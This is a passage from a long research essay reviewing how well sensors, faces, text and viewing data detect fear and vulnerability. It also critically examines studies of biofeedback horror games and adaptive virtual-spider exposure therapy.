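These scores are far below the figures that small studies often report. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists a study of 32 teachers that reported accuracy of up to 100% from skin conductance, and a study of 30 students that reported 95 to 99%. The teacher study used models personalised to each wearer, an advantage that a game could copy if its players supplied labels. But a high score in one small group is weak evidence that a system will work on other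 people. On the easiest dataset in Liu and Ning's benchmark, which has 15 people, models scored about 0.75 when trained on that dataset and 0.15 to 0.20 when trained on the other four.

### How excitement registers as fear

Even a perfect measure of arousal would not show whether a person was enjoying herself. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of how emotions change heart rate, sweating, breathing and other bodily functions. Emotions changed many of these measures, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another and varied a good deal among instances of the same emotion. More recently, *Are you afraid?* found that different frightening scenes produced some of the same brain and body responses, but it compared these responses with a baseline, so it can't separate fear from excitement.

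Researchers disagree about how often pleasure causes a false alarm. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites a meta-analysis in which positive emotions produced weak and variable bodily responses, or none. If so, excitement would cause few false alarms. But in *Are you stressed or just excited?*, a 28-day study of 95 students, the "stress score" on a Garmin smartwatch was higher when students felt moderate or strong positive emotions and had no link with negative ones.

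The horror game *Nevermind* can mistake excitement for stress. It estimates stress from heart rate variability and gets harder when stress rises, by covering the screen with static or flooding a room with milk, to teach players to notice and manage their anxiety. *Biofeedback and Gaming* (Reynolds, 2016), by the game's creator, describes a difficult maze where the sensor often picked up a spike near the exit, although nothing there was threatening. The players were thrilled to have reached the end, and the game was liable to penalise them for it. A game that kept a psychological profile could have added mazes to their list of fears.

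Knowing valence would correct the error in the maze, but the system might still get the cause wrong. MIT Technology Review's *Keep Calm and Play On* (2015) points out that heart monitors and brainwave headsets can't show whether a player is reacting to a monster, the difficulty of the level or something else. If a player is distressed because she has been stuck on the same puzzle for half an hour, a system may detect her distress correctly but log it as a successful scare, and so wrongly learn that its content frightened her.

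Reynolds's studio later added Affectiva software that reads facial expressions through a webcam. In a guest post on Affectiva's blog, Reynolds recalls that using the software's "fear" score, the obvious choice, made the game feel wrong. The studio recorded testers' heart signals and faces together and found that high arousal coincided more with anger, disgust and attention than with fear. Reynolds concluded that *Nevermind* disturbs people more than it scares them, which is plausible for a game with few jump scares.

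But the studio chose its mix of facial signals to reproduce the experience of playing with a heart monitor, so the webcam version could have had the same errors as the heart monitor. The studio reported fewer false positives when it used both sensors together. Checking that properly would require asking players what they felt.

### What a correlation means for one person

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues compared students' reported stress with smartwatch readings in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. For about three months, 781 students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch and answered four short surveys a day. When a student's reported stress rose by one point on a seven-point scale, the watch's 100-point stress score rose by half a point on average. The watch's score also varied by about 20 points with the time of day. The standardised link between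 reported and measured stress was 0.026, where 0 means no link, and for many students it was negative.

The watch did better on sleep, with an association of 0.26 between its measure of sleep duration and students' ratings of their sleep quality. Siepe and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor result on stress: the watch may register pleasant excitement, "stress" may mean different things in the body and the mind, and both measures have flaws. The study excluded students with moderate to high levels of depression, so it can't show how well the watch would work for some of the people who most need protection.

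The table shows what correlations of different sizes mean for individuals. It assumes that the true values and the system's estimates both follow a bell curve. The middle column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true value. The last column gives the share of people in the top tenth by estimate who are also in the top tenth by true value.

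| Correlation | Right about which of two people is higher | Top-tenth picks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.03 | 51% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 56% |

A correlation of 0.3 is respectable in psychology. If a system used a prediction this accurate to pick the most anxious tenth of its users, it would do twice as well as chance but still be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it picked.

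### Faces

The idea that a camera can read fear assumes that frightened people make a recognisable face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and challenged this assumption. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett gives the example of anger, saying that people scowl in about 25% of the cases where they are angry and also scowl when they aren't. Software that treated every scowl as anger would therefore miss about three quarters of the cases of anger and raise false alarms.

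The dispute continued over *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which concluded that emotions and the expected expressions have no meaningful association. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the meta-analysis's own data showed an association as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, or a correlation of about 0.3 compared with an average of about 0.2. A correlation of that size supports the scientific claim that faces carry information about feelings, but it is too weak for reading one person's face with any confidence, as the table shows.

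*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) found that expressions averaged across many people predict feelings better than one person's face does. The study used 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The average expression for each video predicted the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. A single reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan.

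The instructions also helped, because they told participants to use their faces expressively, while someone scrolling alone in bed has no such instructions. The lead author works at Hume AI, a company with a commercial interest in reading emotions, though the paper reports the weak individual results plainly.

The group result may be more useful for a feed. A company that could record a few dozen reactions to a clip might learn that the clip frightens people. It could then show the clip to thousands of others without seeing their faces, though it would not know which of them would stay upset for a week.

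Culture and acting also make it harder to infer emotions from faces. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, people in six countries mimicked expressions and interpreted them, and 63% of the meaning carried over between countries. The study measured what people think a face means, which can differ from what the person showing it feels. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and rely too heavily on posed faces. Posed faces probably also make emotions easier to recognise. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, human observers recognised emotions less accurately the more natural an expression looked.

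### Movement, text and watch time

Brambilla, Boccignone and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Stressful Experience in Virtual Reality Games*, used head and hand movements to detect stress in people playing a virtual-reality horror game. Their model, trained on stress levels that players marked themselves with a slider, told stress from no stress with 84.4% accuracy. That is a strong result for equipment every player already wears, but how strong depends on how often players were stressed. If they were stressed 80% of the time, a program that always answered "stressed" would be 80% accurate. The model also learned from a simplified version of the same game, so the result doesn't show how well it would work in a different one.

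Inactivity is harder to interpret. Yannakakis and Melhart note that a player who does very little may be bored, planning the next quest or talking to a friend on the phone.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), the classic study on inferring lasting traits, used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one Black and one white American, its model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time. It predicted personality much less accurately. Its predictions had a correlation with questionnaire scores of 0.43 for openness to experience and about 0.30 for emotional stability, the trait most closely related to a tendency to worry.

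Language models made this kind of inference easier because they need no training on labelled users. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for personality scores. The average correlation with the users' own questionnaires was 0.29. Newer models may do better, especially with a long private conversation to work from. The possible correlation is limited, though, because people's answers to the same questionnaire vary from one occasion to the next.

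Models can also detect signs of depression in text. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, their model gave a patient with depression a higher risk score than a patient without it 69% of the time. This was about as accurate as screening questionnaires judged against medical records.

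Watch time is a weaker clue to vulnerability than any of these, because it measures attention but not the reason for it. A nurse, a student with an exam and a person with severe health anxiety may all watch a video about heart attacks to the end. In Jamie and colleagues' TikTok test, the accounts that lingered on mental health videos were bots. The feed correctly predicted what they would watch, but any inference that they were vulnerable people would have been wrong.

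Watch time is more informative when the viewing is repeated. Someone who watches heart-attack videos at three in the morning for two weeks is less likely to be a student studying for an exam than someone who watches them once. Researchers would need viewing logs and symptom questionnaires from the same people to measure how much less likely.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and 5% of them are vulnerable to some kind of frightening content. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the vulnerable users, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

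| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not vulnerable | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 people flagged, 400 are vulnerable, so about 30% of the detector's alarms are correct. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 19 times as many people who aren't vulnerable as people who are. This detector also performs better than Liu and Ning's best skin-conductance models. With equal numbers of stressed and calm moments, it would score 0.70 on the measure they used, compared with about 0.44 for those models.

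Anyone who used this detector to exploit vulnerable people would mostly reach people who aren't vulnerable. But vulnerable people are six times as common in the flagged group as in the user base, and a mistake does the feed little harm, since a user who isn't susceptible just swipes past and the feed can use that swipe as another test. If a second signal were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag 320 vulnerable users and 95 others, so 77% of the users flagged twice would be vulnerable. Real signals from the same person tend to share errors, so the improvement would usually be smaller. Even so, a feed that collects hundreds of signals a day doesn't need the first one to be very accurate.

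Using the same detector to protect people would be harder. With one signal, a platform would restrict content for 950 people who didn't need it and miss 100 who did. Requiring both signals would cut the unnecessary restrictions to 95 but raise the number of vulnerable people missed to 180. Whether that is better depends on what the platform does when it flags someone. Spacing out frightening videos would do little harm to the 950 people who didn't need protection, but locking their accounts or contacting their families could do a lot.

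## Experiments with games that respond to the player's body

A validation study can show how well a system detects fear. To test what happens when a game acts on what it detects, researchers have to build the whole affective loop, let people play, and compare the game with a version that doesn't respond to the sensors. For *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation* (2025, revised June 2026), Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca searched papers published from 2015 to 2025 for tests of complete loops. They started with 672 records and ended with 23 systems. In the later rounds of screening, they dropped 45 papers because the game did not adapt or the loop was incomplete.

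### Emotion as a signal and as a goal

Of the 23 systems, 20 adjusted difficulty and seven aimed at the player's emotions; five did both. Lopes and colleagues distinguish affect-informed adaptation, which uses emotion as a clue in pursuing another goal, from affective adaptation, in which the emotion is the goal. In an example of affect-informed adaptation from the review, a platform game measured sweating and changed the size of the platforms and the height of the player's jumps to keep the level about as hard as the player could manage. In an example of affective adaptation, a virtual-reality scene for students used a brainwave headset to estimate how relaxed and attentive they were, and added animals such as puppies or wolves to steer how they felt.

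Frightening players serves no purpose in a game of the first kind, though it may happen by accident, whereas a game of the second kind can target fear. Neither kind needs a body sensor. In a test with 158 players, one version of an arcade game estimated players' feelings from how often they blocked attacks and died, and adjusted the speed of enemy attacks accordingly. Players of this version reported more pleasant feelings than players of two comparison versions.

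The figure of 23 comes from a narrow search that required the phrase "procedural content generation" or its abbreviation. The horror games *Caroline* (2022) and *Code: Terror* (2025) both respond to heart rate, but neither is among the 23. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed biofeedback research that uses other terms.

### *Vanish* and its two kinds of feedback

Only one of the 23 systems, the horror game *Vanish*, got the reviewers' top rating for making horror, stress or anxiety its direct target. Nogueira, Torres and colleagues tested it in *Vanishing scares* (2016). The rules and figures below come from a dissertation by one of the team, *Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (2013), and may differ slightly from those in the later article.

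The player wakes in a maze of tunnels and has to find two folders and carry them back to the start while a creature stalks her. The software builds the maze as she walks, so it can change what lies around the next corner at any time.

Sensors on each player's fingers and thumb measured skin conductance and pulse. Electrodes on the face measured activity in a cheek muscle used in smiling and a brow muscle used in frowning. Before play, the researchers calibrated the system to each person. Players listened to relaxing music, then searched a "Where's Waldo?" picture that did not contain Waldo. After 20 seconds, a scary face replaced the picture and a scream played. Players also watched a comedy clip and a disturbing one, and they rated their own arousal and valence after each step. Statistical models then converted each player's signals into estimates on those two scales. The developers of this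 method had reported 85% accuracy for arousal and 78% for valence.

The team wrote two sets of rules for using the estimates. The equilibria version changed the maze and the creature, without telling the player, to bring her toward a neutral state. The symbiotic version changed the character she controlled, so that she could see and hear her own state in the game.

| Player's state | Equilibria version | Symbiotic version |
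|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Creature less likely to appear; bursting pipes and lamps more likely | Character runs faster but tires sooner; heartbeat gets louder and breathing sounds scared |
| Low arousal | Creature more likely; bursting pipes and lamps less likely | Character runs more slowly but for longer |
| Low valence | Rooms she needs are more likely, as are hiding places during a chase | Tunnel vision |
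| High valence | Those rooms and hiding places are less likely | No special effect |

At extreme arousal, the character in the symbiotic version fainted for two or three seconds and could wake with the creature nearby.

Twenty-four students played both versions and a plain one without biofeedback. The researchers used every possible order equally often, so practice and tiredness should have affected all three versions alike. The analysis covered 23 players because a sensor failed.

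| | Plain | Symbiotic | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average immersion score | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Average tension score | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Players who liked it best | 3 | 9 | 10 |

One player had no favourite. Both biofeedback versions scored reliably higher than the plain game on immersion and tension. Players also reported more positive and fewer negative feelings in the symbiotic version than in the plain one, although the dissertation is inconsistent about which version had the lowest negative score. Ratings of fun did not differ reliably. Some of the preference may reflect enthusiasm for the technology, since 12 of the 23 players correctly identified which version was which, when only about four would be expected to do so by guessing.

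Average arousal and valence, as the sensors estimated them, did not differ reliably between versions either, even though the version meant to bring players toward neutral left them feeling more tense. The averages could stay the same if a game frightened players when they were calm and eased off when they were frightened. One player of the equilibria version described that experience: "when I felt more relaxed, the creature appeared and started chasing me!"

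The symbiotic version came closer to a self-reinforcing loop, in which players' fear changed the game and those changes added to their fear. Several players felt that it intensified their emotions, and one said that hearing the character gasp and its heart race "made me even more agitated". There is no evidence that the effect lasted beyond the session or left anyone worse off.

### An early test on *Half-Life 2*

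The sound of a heartbeat had a similar effect in an older experiment. For *Please Biofeed the Zombies*, Dekker and Champion (2007) altered a level of the shooter *Half-Life 2* so that finger sensors influenced its sounds, colours and zombies. They found that the heartbeat made players more anxious and strengthened their connection to the character.

The game became harder for a player who was mildly calm but easier for one who was deeply calm. If a player's heart rate fell below 80% of her baseline, the game created a new enemy. If her heart rate and skin response both fell below half of baseline, she became invisible to enemies. A healthy player was unlikely to trigger the second rule, because her heart rate would have had to fall by more than half during a zombie attack.

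Fourteen people played the altered level and the standard one for five minutes each, and nine preferred the altered one. This is weak evidence, because if all 14 had chosen by tossing a coin, nine or more would have picked the altered level about one time in five. Six players started with the standard level and eight with the altered one, which roughly balanced the order, but both levels used the same map and players used what they had learned the first time.

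The sensors are a bigger problem. The screen was meant to shake when the heartbeat reading passed 3.8 times the player's baseline. For someone with a baseline of 70 beats a minute, that would be 266, which is faster than a healthy heart can beat. But the screen did shake, and players reacted strongly to it. Dekker and Champion also mention occasional "unbelievable readings", so sensor noise probably triggered some of the effects.

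### Games that are easier for calm players

*Evaluating Player Stress and Motivation Through Biofeedback-Controlled Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025) describes *Code: Terror*, a game in which the player explores an abandoned mansion full of zombies while wearing a smartwatch. The game gets easier when the player's body is calm and harder when it is stressed, a rule called relax-to-win. Heart rate, estimated stress and the loudness of the player's voice control 16 features of the game. Stress makes the character's hands tremble, darkens the edges of the screen and speeds up the enemies. Loud noise lets zombies see further, so a player who screams is easier to find.

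The researchers randomly divided 40 volunteers into two groups of 20. One group played the adaptive game once. The other played a fixed version, took a ten-minute break and then played the adaptive version.

| | Fixed, first play | Adaptive, first play | Adaptive, after playing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and enjoyment (out of 49) | 34.7 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Pressure and tension (out of 35) | 27.0 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
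| Players who finished the game | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The first two columns are the fairer comparison because those players were all new to the game. In the last column, players tried the adaptive version after the other one. Nobody played the two in the opposite order, so the rise in enjoyment on the second play could come partly from knowing the mansion.

Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of biofeedback. The fixed version kept every feature at its minimum, so the adaptive version was always at least as hard. Players may simply have preferred a harder game with more happening on the screen. A better control would drive the game with a recording of someone else's heart, so that the difficulty varied just as much but not in response to the player. The researchers recommend placebo-controlled studies.

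They also conclude that the adaptive game helped players stay calm, but the results don't support this. Their evidence is that the range between a player's highest and lowest heart rate was smaller in the adaptive group than in the fixed group. Range is a poor measure of calm, since it would also be very narrow for someone whose heart rate stayed at 120 throughout. The difference between the versions also didn't appear reliably among the 20 people who played both, and players of the adaptive game said they felt more pressure.

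The stress estimate is doubtful. The watch took about ten heart-rate readings a second, and the software calculated heart rate variability from the last ten, which cover about one second. A heart beating 70 times a minute beats about once in that time, so the readings can't capture how the gaps between beats vary.

Moschovitis and Denisova had tested relax-to-win in *Caroline*, a horror game that used heart rate alone. According to the summary in the *Code: Terror* paper, relax-to-win raised players' motivation but had no significant effect on cognitive or emotional challenge, performance or the difficulty of making decisions. *Code: Terror* also raised motivation but, unlike *Caroline*, affected emotional challenge. It changed many more things at once, which may be why its players noticed more.

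### Three directions of adaptation

Designers can use a player's fear in three main ways. *Bring to Light*, according to its studio, adds scares when the player's heart rate is low. *Code: Terror* and *Caroline* make the game harder when it is high. Other games try to keep the player's fear within a range. The dissertation on *Vanish* describes an earlier system of this kind that raised the difficulty when anxiety was low, lowered it when anxiety was high and left it alone in between. For *Using a bio-metric feedback device to enhance player experience in horror games*, Hedlund and Norrlind built a horror game that used heart rate to try to keep players in constant suspense.

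| Rule | Calm player | Frightened player |
|---|---|---|
| More scares when calm | Gets more scares | Gets a rest, unless other rules add scares |
| Relax-to-win | Gets an easier game | Gets a harder game |
| Hold a band | Gets more challenge or threat | Gets less |

The first and third rules work in much the same way for a calm player, but they can differ for a frightened one, because a rule that only adds scares cannot remove those already on the screen. Relax-to-win does the reverse by rewarding calm, although researchers sometimes blur the difference. The *Code: Terror* paper describes its system as fundamentally in line with relax-to-win, but the system became easier when the player was highly anxious, which is close to the opposite.

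In an invented example, suppose a scare raises a player's heart rate by 10 beats a minute. In a relax-to-win game, every extra beat makes the game hard enough to add another 0.6 of a beat. The total rise is then

10 + 6 + 3.6 + … = 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25

The rise settles at 10/(1 + 0.6), or about 6, in a game that eases off by the same amount, and stays at 10 in a game that doesn't respond to her heart rate. This is the same arithmetic as the feed model, with fear in place of a topic's share.

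Relax-to-win can still be a useful design despite the difference between 25 and 6, because it is meant to give the player a reason to calm herself and show her when she has succeeded. If slow breathing cuts the 0.6 to 0.3, her total rise is about 14, and she has practised something useful, which is why *Nevermind* uses stress this way. But a skill that works inside a game may not carry over to an exam or a crowded train. In the game's original poster, *Nevermind*, Reynolds (2013) planned clinical trials to test it more rigorously.

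A game that tries to keep a player's bodily response within a set range carries the risk described earlier, that it will keep strengthening its content if she habituates. A relax-to-win game would be easier for her.

### Players who cannot calm down

Relax-to-win works only if the player can lower her own arousal. If she can't, the extra difficulty gives her more to be stressed about. In the invented example, if each one-beat rise in her heart rate led to a further rise of at least one beat, her fear would keep climbing until either the game or her body reached its limit.

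*Code: Terror* has such limits, but they are high. Enemies can move six times as fast as their minimum speed, and the screen can shake ten times as fast. The game also uses heart rate without adjusting it for the individual. The character's breathing rate, for instance, is the player's heart rate divided by 100. If one player has a resting heart rate of 90 and another 60, the first player's character starts out breathing 50% faster, even if both players feel equally relaxed. An unfit player, or one who arrived nervous, would face a harder game from the start.

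Of the 20 people who met the adaptive version first, only six finished and two ran out of time. The published results are averages for the whole group, so they don't show whether the other 12 had the highest heart rates or whether their stress rose as the game got harder. If a few players had grown more and more stressed while most enjoyed the challenge, average enjoyment could still have gone up.

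In the laboratory, the spiral usually ends when the character dies, the session reaches its time limit or the player stops, and the researcher is close by. At home, the main protection is the player's willingness to quit, which a game can weaken by adding social pressure. Pulsoid's *Pilgrim of Darkness*, a promotional post for a commercial horror game, advertises sessions for up to four people in which one person's panic can make the game harder for the whole team. The post presents this as good material for streaming, and among friends it may well be. But it adds to the distress of someone prone to panic the embarrassment of letting the others down, whether by panicking or by quitting.

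Designers could soften the rule with the sensors the games already use. They could set difficulty relative to each player's own baseline, cap it well below the maximum, or make the game ease off when arousal stays high for several minutes. The last change would make relax-to-win keep arousal within a range for the players who most need it.

### Designers that learn

The games described so far follow rules that people wrote in advance. Lopes and colleagues counted 21 uses of such rules and similar methods for adapting content across the 23 systems, and only five uses of machine learning. A program that learns could infer what frightens a player.

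The racetrack generator mentioned earlier, for example, builds tracks to match a target arousal trace. The program proposes a track, receives a reward based on how closely the predicted arousal matches the target, and gradually improves. The predictions come from recordings of earlier players, so the program can try thousands of tracks without anyone driving them. Its success therefore depends on whether a new player reacts like the people in the recordings.

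Only one of the 23 reviewed systems, a virtual-reality exercise game, used reinforcement learning. In the game, 19 players rated the difficulty of each maze and the program chose the next one. Its developers first trained the program on simulated players, then let it adjust to real ones. Lopes and colleagues excluded a program that learns to adapt virtual spiders for people who fear them, because its developers had tested it only on artificial subjects.

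Simulation is attractive because a single person supplies so little data. The *Vanish* team logged 430 events in six gaming sessions used to test a separate analysis tool, or about 72 a session. That is very few trials for a program that starts with no information about how players react, and in a horror game each trial may frighten the player. A program that starts with a model of how most people react needs far fewer, since it only has to learn how this person differs.

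The *Vanish* team planned to keep such a record. Their proposed "affective reaction profile" would store how a player responds to each kind of event, and the game would then choose the event most likely to produce the desired emotional state. The dissertation suggests updating it with an exponential average, which can be written as

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × latest reaction

where α sets how quickly the profile changes. If the entry for falling pipes is 4, the latest reaction is 8 and α is 0.25, the new entry is 5. This simple sum is enough to build a psychological profile of someone's fears, and whether it is used to spare her or to scare her depends on what the designer calls the desired state. The team knew that this was delicate. They named the part of the software that alters the game after GLaDOS, the manipulative AI in the *Portal* games, partly as a warning about the ethics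 of their research.

Dekker and Champion suggested a more direct approach for multiplayer games, in which one player would see another's body signals and use them to try to set off that person's phobias. The human opponent would do the optimizing and would have an incentive to find whatever worked best.

Another limit is that a game with a fixed stock of scares eventually runs out of new ones. Language models could remove this limit, but none of the 23 systems used one to create its content. Lopes and colleagues expect that such models could write dialogue, stories and scenarios to suit a player, but they regard a model as only the content generator. The game would still need an estimate of the player's state and an explicit goal. They also expect problems with cost, consistency, control and safety. Consistency is important for a learned profile because, if every scare is new, the game can't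 look up how the player reacted to it last time. Each new scare has to be matched to earlier ones that it resembles.

### What happened to the players afterwards

The experiments on *Vanish*, *Half-Life 2* and *Code: Terror* measured players' feelings during the session or soon after it. The *Vanish* questionnaire covered negative feelings and tension, the *Code: Terror* questionnaire covered pressure, and Dekker and Champion, who used *Half-Life 2*, relied mainly on interviews and video. None of the three experiments recorded sleep, nightmares or anxiety in the following days. The closest thing to a follow-up was the ten-minute break in the *Code: Terror* experiment, when the researchers confirmed that players' heart rates had returned to baseline and asked how they felt.

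Tension during play can't replace those missing measurements, because in horror it often rises with enjoyment. Both rose in *Code: Terror*. In *Vanish*, tension rose while players in the symbiotic version reported better moods. A player with a high tension score may be enjoying the game or may sleep badly for a week afterward, and the researchers' questionnaires were not designed to distinguish these cases.

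The volunteers were also unlikely to be the people at greatest risk. The *Vanish* team asked anyone with a psychological or cardiovascular illness not to take part, which was responsible but means their results don't apply to those people. Volunteers for *Code: Terror* had been playing video games for almost 16 years on average. Dekker and Champion preferred people interested in adventure, fantasy or horror.

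Even the evidence on people who merely dislike horror is poor. Dekker and Champion conclude that such players found the standard level more engaging than the altered one. But their tables show that both players who disliked horror preferred the altered level, while only three of the seven horror fans did. Preference isn't quite the same as engagement, but a group of two is too small to support much of a conclusion about either. In the *Vanish* experiment, players who liked horror had more fun than those who didn't. That comparison combined all three versions of the game, so it can't show whether adaptation made the game worse for people who disliked horror. It also counted each player's three sessions as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

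The three experiments had 78 players in total. Even if researchers had contacted all of them a week later and found nobody with lasting distress, a standard statistical rule implies that the true rate among similar people could still be almost 4%. For a game that sells a million copies, that would be nearly 40,000 people. The true rate may be close to zero, but 78 players are too few to establish that.

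Longer studies are possible. One of the 23 reviewed systems, an online role-playing game whose enemies learned to imitate the player, ran for four weeks with 171 people. It used no body sensors, and only 30 players answered the questionnaire, but it shows that people will keep playing an experimental game at home for weeks. A study with the same design that used a heart-rate game and measured players' sleep and anxiety each week could show whether their reactions weaken or strengthen with repeated play.

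Existing data from the *Vanish* study might offer a first hint. The team used every order of the three versions equally often, so they could compare players' reactions in their first, second and third sessions, regardless of version. The comparison would cover only about an hour of play by healthy students.

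## Studies of controlled fear in therapy and recreation

The game experiments stopped measuring soon after play ended, but clinical trials go on for weeks or months because they test whether frightening people can leave them better off. In exposure therapy, a patient faces what she fears in gradual steps until it frightens her less. Virtual reality lets a therapist simulate a spider, an audience or a sheer drop on demand.

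### A spider that adapts to the person

Therapists who use virtual spiders usually choose one for each patient by hand, which takes time and some guesswork about what will frighten her. Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2024), in *Spiders Based on Anxiety*, gave that job to a program that learns. It could vary six attributes of the spider:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Way of moving | Standing, walking, jumping |
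| Amount of movement | Slight, moderate, too much |
| Closeness | Far away, in the middle, very close |
| Size | Small, medium, large |
| Hair | Without, with |
| Colour | Grey, red, black |

The virtual spider had five attributes with three settings each and one with two, which allowed 486 possible spiders. A sensor on the palm measured skin conductance, and the software converted the reading to an anxiety score from 0 to 10. Every 20 seconds the program raised or lowered one attribute by one step.

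The program used Q-learning, the same method as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender. It kept a table estimating how much reward would follow each possible change to each spider. It usually made the change with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picked one at random in case another worked better. After each change, it updated that change's estimate using the reward it had just received and the highest estimate for the new spider.

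The reward peaked at a desired anxiety level, which a therapist would set in real treatment. The formula comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)* (2021), which tested the idea on 100 simulated patients. For the two targets in the later study, 3 and 7, it works out as

reward = (2e^(−d²/50) − 1.375)/0.625

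where d is the gap between measured and desired anxiety. In an example that the researchers adapted from their logs, the target is 7, and a small, hairless red spider is walking about at a middle distance. The person's anxiety is 4, which earns a reward of 0.47. The program makes the spider move more, anxiety rises to 6, and the reward rises to 0.93. It then makes the spider jump, which brings anxiety to 7 and the reward to 1.

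The reward depends only on how far a person's anxiety is from the target of 7, so an anxiety of 10 would also earn 0.47, while an anxiety of 3 would earn 0.12. The formula therefore gives a higher reward to terror than to mild unease. The researchers addressed this outside the reward by allowing only one small change at a time and stopping the session if a person reached maximum anxiety.

### The test against fixed rules

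Twenty-two people without a spider phobia tried both the learning program and a set of fixed rules. Each session lasted 280 seconds and followed a relaxing nature scene. Half used the learning program first. The target anxiety level was 3 for the first 140 seconds of each session and 7 for the rest. In the table, the typical miss is the square root of the average squared difference between measured and target anxiety.

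| | Learning program | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| People whose skin conductance rose with the target | 22 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Typical miss at target 3 | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Typical miss at target 7 | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Rise in self-reported distress (out of 100) | 22 | 15 |
| People who found this spider more stressful | 19 | 2 |

The learning program was clearly better at the higher target, but it brought people only to about 6 on average. Seventeen of the 22 people also found its spider more exciting, so part of the rise in skin conductance may have come from excitement.

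The fixed rules may have been a weak baseline. They set each attribute according to how far the person's anxiety fell short of the target. Under the published thresholds, a spider could be jumping, very close, large or black only if the shortfall exceeded 7 points, which is impossible when the target is 7. If the software applied these thresholds as published, the rules could not produce the most frightening spiders. It may have applied them more loosely, since the paper's example of the rules includes a jumping spider.

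The learning program also had only 280 seconds to learn, in which it could show at most 14 spiders, or 3% of the possible ones.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues argue that different people need different spiders, because the spiders that frightened each participant most fell into eight groups. They add that participants reacted most strongly to spiders from their own group, but this is partly circular because each participant's strongest reaction determined their group. Showing participants the same spiders again on another day would be a better test.

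The study does not show whether the program can treat arachnophobia. The researchers excluded people with the phobia because they themselves had no clinical qualifications, and they did not measure whether participants became less afraid of spiders. They expect the program to work at least as well on patients, whose reactions are stronger, but they warn that patients may avoid looking at the spider. If a patient shut her eyes and calmed down, the program would respond with a more frightening spider, and she might open her eyes to find it next to her.

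### Why exposure can reduce fear

The older explanation of why exposure therapy works is habituation. When a patient stays in a room with a spider, her fear usually peaks and then subsides, and the peak is lower the next time.

Many psychologists now put more weight on inhibitory learning. On this account, the patient's old association between spiders and danger never disappears. Instead, she learns that a spider can be there without anything terrible happening, and this new association suppresses the old one. The gap between what she expected and what happened matters most. If she was 90% sure that she would faint when the spider came within a metre, but didn't faint when it did, she has learned a lot, even if she was terrified throughout.

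The two accounts differ on what a machine should control. If patients improve through habituation, a program that tracks fear is at least measuring the right thing. But if they improve through inhibitory learning, a program could hold a patient's anxiety at exactly 7 for half an hour and teach her very little, because its spider never did what she dreaded.

Inhibitory learning also explains why fear can return after some months, in a new place or after another fright, because the old association survives. A patient who is calm around a virtual spider may still run from a real one at home two days later, so trials need to test people later and with real spiders.

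Exposure therapy can fail if the patient is hardly frightened and so has nothing to unlearn. It can also fail if she leaves when she is most afraid, because the relief of escaping teaches her to escape again. Sensitization, in which she ends up more afraid, is more likely when she has no control over the exposure and it is intense and sudden, as jump scares are by design.

Content that keeps getting stronger to produce the same fear could be cause for concern in a horror game, but in therapy it may be the goal. A patient is getting better if it now takes a large, hairy, jumping spider to frighten her as much as a small grey one did a month ago.

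### Patients who get worse or drop out

Trials of virtual reality exposure mostly report good results. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 randomised trials with 1,649 participants. Phobia symptoms fell by 0.98 standard deviations relative to the control groups, so the average treated patient did better than about 84% of the controls. The effect on post-traumatic stress was about half as large. Many of the controls were on a waiting list, and outperforming no treatment is easier than outperforming another therapy.

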